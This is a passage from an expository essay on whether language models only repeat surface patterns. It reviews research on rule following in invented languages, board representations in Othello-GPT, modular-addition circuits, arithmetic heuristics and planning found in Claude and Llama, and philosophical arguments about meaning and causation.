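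Defenders can abuse the distinction between competence and performance more easily than critics can, because blaming every failure on performance makes the claim of competence impossible to test. Grzankowski and colleagues avoid this by asking which explanation fits best. A pupil who does well on one teacher's tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has most likely seen the questions before. That would not be the best explanation if the pupil failed only when the print was too small. By this standard, the altered problems give some reason to doubt that the models of 2024 had a general grasp of word problems, but little reason to think they couldn't do arithmetic.

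### Rules of an invented language

A stronger test would use tasks where word frequencies favor a wrong answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* does this by describing invented languages to a model and asking it to write in them, without giving examples. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they counted as two models. They collected 50 outputs from each model for every rule.

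One group of tests measured how often models wrote letter pairs that are rare in English. In the first condition, the prompt asked for an ordinary story. In the second, it also listed the rare pairs. In the third, it presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed unusual text from their prompts, the second and third conditions would give similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output. Its last column covers a separate translation test.

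| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed only | Rare pairs as a language | Better than random text on the hardest translation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% | yes |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% | yes |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% | yes |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% | no |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | no |

Qwen3's 7.6% is low because its output includes its reasoning, which is in English. Without the reasoning, the figure is 62.9%. Four of the five models clearly used the rare pairs much more when the instructions called for them than when the prompt only listed them. Listing them also had a small effect, so echoing explains part of the increase. For Llama, the difference between the last two story conditions was small enough to be due to chance.

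In another test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. In a second version of the instructions, the added verb had to be unrelated to the one before it. Verbs that occur near each other in English usually have related meanings, so following this instruction means choosing verbs that are less likely to occur together. Every model chose less closely related verbs under the second version, although some often left out the ending.

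The translation tests had definite answers. In one, the endings *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz* marked the past, present and future in the first language but the future, past and present in the second, so copying an ending would change the tense. The model had to apply about 15 such rules together, and all five models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. The hardest translation had about 17 rules and used mostly numbers and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the answer exactly.

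The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 characteristic strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts. They also tested a very large n-gram model on 12 versions of the translation prompts, and it predicted a token from the right answer for only one version. Memorised text is therefore an unlikely explanation for the successes.

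A critic could answer that applying a stated rule is itself a familiar pattern, because training text is full of definitions and puzzles. The paper accepts that nearly everything in it counts as pattern matching if patterns can be that abstract. But a pattern such as "do what the definition says" is not a word frequency, and the counting sense of "just statistics" would lose its meaning if it included such patterns.

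The study looks only at output, so it can't identify how the models followed the rules. A copying mistake left two of the three intended wordings identical in the condition that only listed the rare pairs. Llama's weak results are hard to interpret because a base model may not treat a prompt as a request. Despite these limits, the study has several clear successes, and one is enough to refute the claim that language models can never do more than repeat surface patterns.

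### What a new proof can show

Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim argues that models now reason as well as or better than human experts in many abstract fields, including research mathematics, and that this weakens the case for calling them brittle. Research mathematics is a useful test because the training text does not contain solutions to open problems.

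A model that proves a new theorem can't have retrieved the proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. If the proof also passes a proof checker, it is very unlikely to be a lucky arrangement of common phrases. A proof checker is a program that rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones, however plausible that step sounds. One such proof would refute the claim that a language model can only repeat what it has read.

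A correct proof would not show how the model learned to find proofs. Pretraining on mathematical papers could teach a model the standard techniques, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could teach it to combine them. Frequency may still influence which ideas a model tries first, as it influenced how GPT-4 decoded ciphers. A proof checker can't test these possibilities, because it examines only the finished argument.

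## Whether models compute with more than surface patterns

Testing a model's answers covers only its output. To find out how the model reached an answer, researchers examine the numbers it computes between the prompt and the output.

### What probes and interventions can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the colour of a disc on a game board, from the vectors inside a transformer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If the probe is accurate on examples it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about the property.

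A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Similarly, passengers can read the time from a car's dashboard clock, but the car would drive the same way if someone set the clock wrong. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers perform an intervention. They change a vector partway through the computation, so that a probe would read something different from it, and let the network finish. If the output changes in the way the new information requires, the network was using it.

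Both methods need a comparison. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input, so researchers compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one. Almost any large change to a network will damage its output, so they also check that a targeted change has an effect that a random or unrelated change does not.

### The board in Othello-GPT

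In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a small language model trained only on the moves of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but a transcript lists only the squares played, such as C5 or D6.

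The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most probable was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a second model of the same design without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it had not seen, this model made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

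Linear probes for the colour of each square were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, against 26% for the untrained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained a linear probe to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black, and it was right 99.6% of the time. The network represents "mine" in the same way whether black or white is to move, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every turn, which it can't do.

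To intervene, Li and colleagues changed the vectors until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed ten moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change more simply, by adding their probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the vectors.

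| Change to the represented board | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| recolour a disc, board reachable in a legal game (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| recolour a disc, board unreachable in a legal game (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| recolour a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

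An average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions, because each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move included and once as a legal move left out. The unreachable boards are the strongest evidence because no game contains them, so the network cannot have learned from its data which moves usually follow them.

This shows that Othello-GPT computes a board and uses it, but not that it works out the board as a person would. A person can update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It seems to apply many small rules in parallel instead. For example, one neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

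Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron's activity, and this described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. They then switched off the neurons they had linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The tenfold difference supports their descriptions of the neurons, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

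The network also seems to have a shortcut for the end of the game. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a network can predict legal moves well from little more than which squares are empty. But changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network appears to use both the board and the shortcut.

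Models with other architectures also learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models represented the board in very similar ways.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers best understand how a network computes in the case of modular addition, where the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add this way, with 113 as the fixed number. They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs for training.

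The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The network had first memorised answers and then learned a procedure. Nobody could have detected this change from its accuracy on the training pairs, which was perfect before and after.

The procedure is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. Take 7 + 8, which gives 3.

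1. Turn each number into an angle, with 30° for each hour. So 7 becomes 210°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5, and 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87.
2. Combine them with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:
   cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
   sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1
   The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or three o'clock.
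3. Give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which the same kind of formula yields from the numbers in step 2. The score is 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbours, 2 and 4.
4. Repeat the calculation with the hand turning faster, and add up the scores. At five times the speed, each hour is 150°.

| Hours between the candidate and the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
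|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score at normal speed | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| score at five times the speed | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The fourth step matters more with 113 numbers, because at normal speed the right answer would score less than 0.2% higher than its neighbours. The network uses five speeds: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the normal one. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

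Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing any one of the five speeds from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of what the network computed had been making its answers worse.

The researchers also tracked the change during training. The circular procedure began to form after about 1,400 rounds, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. From round 9,400, weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks parameters, removed the network's memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never learned the procedure. The data and task were the same with and without such a constraint, so the training method determined whether a network memorised the answers or learned to compute them.

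*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extended the result, reporting that networks whose neurons had seemed to work differently share one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, the remainders a number leaves when divided by several suitable numbers are enough to identify it within a certain range.

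Modular multiplication had seemed less orderly, because earlier analyses found every possible frequency in the networks that learned it. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Analysis with the right tool shows that the network replaces multiplication with addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, when counting restarts at 7, 2 equals 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 equals 3<sup>3</sup>, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. Researchers who find no algorithm inside a network may therefore have used the wrong method to look for it.

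These are tiny networks trained for a single task. They show that learning from examples can produce an exact algorithm, but a chatbot trained on text may add numbers by a different method.

### Arithmetic in larger models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a simplified substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how features affect one another in this substitute, then tested the results by intervening on the original model.

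"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum as near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a small lookup table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of how it calculates.

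The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. The model uses the same small calculation for both sums and citations, which a table of common phrases would not do.

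*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the way four other language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to remainders or patterns of digits.

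Rules like these can together pick out an exact answer that none of them picks out alone. For 226 − 68, suppose each of three rules adds one point to each number that fits it.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 218 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that the model depends on its rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer.

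They also looked at why the model makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant rules than the ones it got right, but in total those rules gave the right answer a little less support. One would expect approximate rules to fail this way, whereas a program that carries digits would get every sum right. The researchers concluded that the model uses neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

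Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method like the one on the clock. A helix rises as it turns, so a position on it can give both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues regard such cycles as only part of the mechanism. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than their names suggest, because a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 responds to one place on a cycle of ten, and the networks trained on modular addition also combine remainders to identify a number. Whether this kind of rule counts as a heuristic or as part of an algorithm depends on whether it works for most numbers or for all of them.

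The rules do not depend much on how a problem is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain sums, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that served all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of such errors in addition and subtraction.

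They take this to mean the failures come from different activity in shared machinery, rather than from separate machinery for each format. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed attempt, and the copied activity may already contain the answer. The models have at most eight billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 add.

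### Steps that do not appear in the text

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use intermediate steps to get from a prompt to the next word, which someone who thinks of a language model as autocomplete would not expect. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found that a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like a memorised association, contributed to the original answer alongside the two-step inference.

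The model uses some of these same steps in different languages. Researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, which put the model in an unusual state. Still, English word frequencies cannot explain why the change worked in French and Chinese.

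Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model prepares for words beyond the next one, because a writer who waits until the end of a line to choose its last word may find that no rhyme fits the sentence. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

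When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended with a different word. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable earlier in the line, as part of a comparison that could end with "rabbit". In another test on 25 poems, they inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the lines ended with the inserted word. In the poem where they tried the change at different positions, it had an effect only at the line break.

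The model still outputs one token at a time, but some of the computation behind an early token concerns a later one. Pretraining scores each token separately, but the model probably learns to plan anyway because a likely last word helps it predict the words that lead to it. The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed it in the others, or the model may not always plan. They say the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published cases come from that quarter. These cases show that the mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

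In 2025 Anthropic also studied how Claude places line breaks in text with lines of limited width. Suppose each line holds 80 characters, the current one has 74, and the next word has eight letters. Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 83 characters, so the model should predict a line break. The text doesn't include a character count, and tokens differ in length, so the model has to compute the count itself.

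According to Astral Codex Ten, Claude represents the character count as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by rotating one curve against another. A separate dimension for every count would use too much of the model's capacity, and a single number would be too imprecise. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, calls his explanation of the geometry half-hearted, but his main point doesn't depend on the details. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, and the model does it by measuring and comparing lengths, not by recalling which tokens usually come before a break.

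### Which rule a network learns

The same examples often fit both a shallow rule and a deeper one, as they did in modular addition. A classic case in the study of grammar is turning a statement into a question, as when "The walrus has eaten" becomes "Has the walrus eaten?" One rule that produces this question moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. This rule is linear because it depends only on word order. Another rule that works here moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which makes it hierarchical, since it depends on how phrases fit inside other phrases.

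The two rules give different results for "The walrus that can swim has eaten". The linear rule produces "Can the walrus that swim has eaten?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Has the walrus that can swim eaten?" A network trained only on examples that fit both rules could learn either one.

Futrell and Mahowald describe two studies that trained networks on the same examples. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned the linear rule. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained language models with a more realistic objective, and these models learned the hierarchical rule.

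Critics were right that a network can master its examples with the wrong rule, as the earlier failure showed. But that failure doesn't mean that text without explicit grammar always leads to the wrong rule, because the same text led to the right one under a different training objective. Defenders can't assume that a network will learn the deeper rule either, since that depended on which objective the researchers chose.

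### A theorem about hidden concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask when next-token prediction will make a model represent the concepts behind a text. They assume that every text comes from hidden concepts *c*, such as its topic or tone, which influence both the context *x* and the next token *y*:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*x*|*c*) *p*(*y*|*c*) *p*(*c*).

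The sum runs over all possible combinations of concepts. Let *f*(*x*) be the final vector, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions,

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** log *p*(*c*|*x*) + *b*.

Here log *p*(*c*|*x*) lists the logarithms of the probabilities of every combination of concepts given the context, and **A** and *b* are a matrix and a vector that stay the same for all contexts. The model's vector is therefore a fixed linear mixture of these logarithms, plus a constant. If this holds, it helps explain why linear probes work so well and why adding a vector can change what a model represents. Evidence multiplies probabilities, so it adds to their logarithms, and adding a vector then has the same effect as adding evidence for a concept.

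The conditions are demanding:

- The model has enough data, capacity and training for its probabilities to match the true ones.
- The vocabulary includes enough tokens with sufficiently different output vectors.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For the tokens used in the proof, seeing one instead of another barely changes how probable each concept is.

Liu and colleagues consider the conditions mild, but the last one fails in the example of the two coins, where the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. The probability that the coin is the first one is 90% after a single head and 10% after a single tail, which is a large difference. The table shows the log odds of two events after a run of heads. An event's log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't.

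| Heads in a row | Log odds that it is the first coin | Log odds that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 21.97 | 2.20 |

A perfect predictor's scores for heads and tails must follow the last column, which levels off near 2.20. The evidence about the coin keeps growing, so no linear formula can relate it to those scores. The example shows that the theorem's conclusion does not follow from accurate prediction alone. It doesn't refute the theorem, because it fails to meet one of the theorem's conditions.

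The researchers' tests on simulated data and on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families were consistent with their result. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables are concepts people would recognise, but the same mathematics would apply if other variables had generated the text.

### Accurate predictions from a poor model

Vafa and colleagues' model of planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but gave absurd forces. Their model of Manhattan contained an accurate map but made illegal turns. Prediction accuracy alone therefore does not show what a network has learned.

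Othello allows a closer comparison, because researchers trained the same network design on two kinds of games. Li and colleagues collected about 140,000 championship games, far fewer than the 20 million random ones, and strong players avoid many legal moves. The network trained on championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Even the better kind of probe misclassified at least 9% of board squares when applied to that network.

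*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Vafa and colleagues of whether such networks treat identical boards the same way, regardless of the moves that led to them. When two openings lead to the same board, the same next moves are legal, so a network that relies on the board should accept the same moves after both, while one that relies on familiar sequences may not. The network trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games accepted some moves after one opening and rejected them after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the championship-trained network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid.

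Cao and colleagues think that the championship network probably memorised statistics of the sequences it saw. Its failure under unusual moves supports this. But it also had some information about the board, since probes could read the board's squares from it much more accurately than from an untrained network. Cao and colleagues found that even the network trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves, and that the total rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

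The difference between a surface pattern and an algorithm is often how many cases a rule covers. A stored answer to 226 − 68 covers one problem. A neuron in Llama 3 8B that responds to results between 150 and 180 could apply to nearly 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000, although it can't solve any of them alone. Carrying and borrowing digits works for numbers of any length. A model can use all three kinds of rule, and it may rely on different kinds for subtraction and grammar, or for the opening of a board game and its last few moves.

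## Whether text can teach meaning and causes

A network can compute a board position or a sum and still have learned only how pieces of text relate to each other. Its words might not be about anything, an argument Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made. The patterns among those words also might not match the causes in the world, an argument that comes from Judea Pearl's work on what observation alone can establish.

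### The octopus on the telegraph cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*.

Knowing the conventional meaning of the words is often not enough to understand what a speaker means. Someone who says "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon" is talking about a pose with one hand inside a coat. To work that out, a listener has to know something about Napoleon and guess what the speaker wants to convey.

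A text contains the expressions but not the intents. Bender and Koller tell a story to show why they think nobody could recover the intents from the expressions alone:

1. A and B, who both speak English, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable.
2. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. It learns to predict B's replies and notices which words occur in similar contexts.
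3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk about daily life goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent.
4. A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O can't connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B did to similar messages, and A may well accept this.
5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no useful answer.

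Bender and Koller conclude that A supplied the meaning all along, because people assume that anyone who writes English means something by it. When they prompted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with a similar plea for help, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current chatbots, which are trained largely on text, give sensible advice about the bear, so the last step no longer describes what such systems can do. The octopus may have failed because it had read nothing about bears, rather than because it lacked meaning. It had seen only the messages of two people who had never discussed them, while a language model's training text includes survival guides. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that a learner without meaning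 can only memorise, and networks trained on modular addition learned a procedure that also works for sums they had never seen.

### Unit tests and a Thai library

A second thought experiment uses computer programs instead of conversation. Suppose developers train a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what any program does when it runs. They then ask the model to run a program. Bender and Koller admit that this request is ridiculous and say that is their point, because the training data don't include what the model would need to do it.

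Colleagues told Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input (for example, that square(9) should return 81). Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

This concession weakens their argument considerably. A language model does not need a special component for reading unit tests, because it processes them as ordinary text. A model that learns to predict the right results for new functions has learned something about what programs do. English text contains similar passages, such as a recipe followed by a complaint that the cake collapsed.

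In the lecture *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) puts the listener in the octopus's place. You are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food but nobody to talk to, and someone has removed every document that contains pictures or another language. Could you learn Thai? You might look for a translation of a book you know well, but Bender argues that this works only because you bring in outside information.

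She is right that the reader needs the familiar book. But with no pictures or foreign words to help, the reader could recognise the translation only if patterns in the Thai, such as which names often appear together, reflected the story. So Thai text has structure that someone can match with things outside it.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word for an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. No child learns by predicting trillions of tokens, so these findings, though good evidence about how children learn, are weak evidence about a system that does.

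Their conclusion applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. They allow that photographs, or labels showing how sentences relate, could teach some aspects of meaning. Developers also train chatbots on human judgements and often on images, so the argument may not apply to a chatbot even if it applies to its base model.

### Relations between words and links to things

People in this debate often mean different things by "understanding". In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes inferential semantics from referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, for example that "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics connects words with things in the world, for example the word "car" with the cars in the street. Søgaard finds five positions in earlier work and adds his own.

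| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | What would connect words with things |
|---|---|---|---|
| all syntax | no | no | nothing in the model |
| inference only | yes | no | nothing in the model |
| internal match | yes | yes | the model's concepts have the same structure as the things |
| chain of speakers | yes | yes | the words come from people who used them for those things |
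| chatbots only | yes | only after training on feedback | people's responses during training |
| Søgaard's own | yes | yes | both the internal match and the chain of speakers |

Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the first row but suspects that they belong in the second, because a model without even inferential semantics would have to memorise every inference it makes, and models are too small for that. But his standard is low, since he counts any broad network of concepts with some recognisable relations as a world model. That includes WordNet, a database of word relations that few people would say understands English. He also limits understanding to text in its linguistic context, which leaves out the communicative intents that Bender and Koller care about.

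The internal match requires the relations among vectors to resemble the relations among things, but the vector for "dog" need not resemble a dog. Suppose a table gives the distances between three unnamed towns as 3, 4 and 6 kilometres, and a map shows three towns at those distances. You can match each town in the table to one on the map, although no single entry in the table identifies a town. If all three distances were equal, you couldn't, because every possible matching would fit.

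Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages without any translated text. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inference. In 2020 Bender and Koller said that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages became accurate enough, that would show that translation does not require understanding. The two sides would draw opposite conclusions from the same success because they disagree about whether matching structures amounts to meaning. Søgaard claims evidence only for "weak" reference, a match with some other representation of the world, such as an image model's.

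Another view is that names refer through a chain of speakers. A man is called James because someone gave him the name and other people picked it up, not because he fits a description. On this view, a model's "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because it comes from people who used the name for him. This is a plausible account of names, but it seems too generous as an account of understanding, because a bigram model trained on the same books would be part of the same chain.

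Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots, which are trained on feedback, use words that refer to things. Suppose a model was already so good that training on feedback changed none of its parameters. On this view, the trained copy's words would refer to things and the untrained copy's would not, even though the two models are identical. He finds this absurd, but a defender could answer that a real banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history.

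### Whether meaning explains what a model does

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) proposes that a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help causally explain its behavior. Experiments can help check whether a system meets this condition. She thinks language models fail it. People use words systematically, so the positions of words in text correlate with their meanings, and a model sensitive only to those positions will still produce text that looks meaningful. She calls this the Statistical Hypothesis.

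Her main example is a psychological test about a woman named Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017 the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that simple word-vector models, which are older than transformers, show the same pattern.

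A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how this can happen. "Feminist" is (1, 0) and "bank teller" is (0, 1), so "feminist bank teller", their average, is (0.5, 0.5). Linda's description is (0.9, 0.1) because it occurs mostly near words like "feminist". Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

| Phrase | Cosine similarity to Linda's description |
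|---|---|
| feminist | 0.99 |
| feminist bank teller | 0.78 |
| bank teller | 0.11 |

The phrase with "feminist" comes closer than "bank teller" alone, and nothing in the calculation represents what a feminist is or how probable anything is. Titus is right that word positions are enough to explain this for these models, and that they explain it more simply.

Her extension to transformers is weaker. She counts any model trained to predict text from data about word placement as a "statistics-of-occurrence" model, which is the estimation sense of "statistical". The Statistical Hypothesis adds that such a model responds only to which words occur together, which is close to the counting sense, but the model's training does not establish this.

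Researchers can test whether what a model's internal features stand for explains its behaviour by changing those features. Titus considers such experiments promising, but thought a study of BERT, an early transformer, gave no strong evidence of understanding. Lindsey and colleagues have since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas with those for California, and the model named Sacramento instead of Austin. The effect is predictable from what the features stand for, which is the kind of explanation Titus asks for. She could answer that they stand only for the word "Texas" and the words that usually appear near it. That answer is harder to defend for the features for "opposite", because replacing them had the same effect in English, French and Chinese, where the nearby words differ.

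### Two lamps and one table

Pearl's argument applies to any kind of data. Let *X* and *Y* be yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of two lamps is on. Each lamp is on half the time, and the two are in the same state 90% of the time.

| | *Y* on | *Y* off |
|---|---|---|
| ***X* on** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| ***X* off** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Several kinds of wiring would produce this table. *X* might control *Y* but fail one time in ten, *Y* might control *X* with the same failure rate, or a hidden timer might control both. These wirings differ in what happens when someone forces *X* on, overriding whatever normally controls it.

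| Wiring | Chance that *Y* is on when *X* happens to be on | Chance that *Y* is on when someone forces *X* on |
|---|---|---|
| *X* controls *Y* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Y* controls *X* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| a timer controls both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

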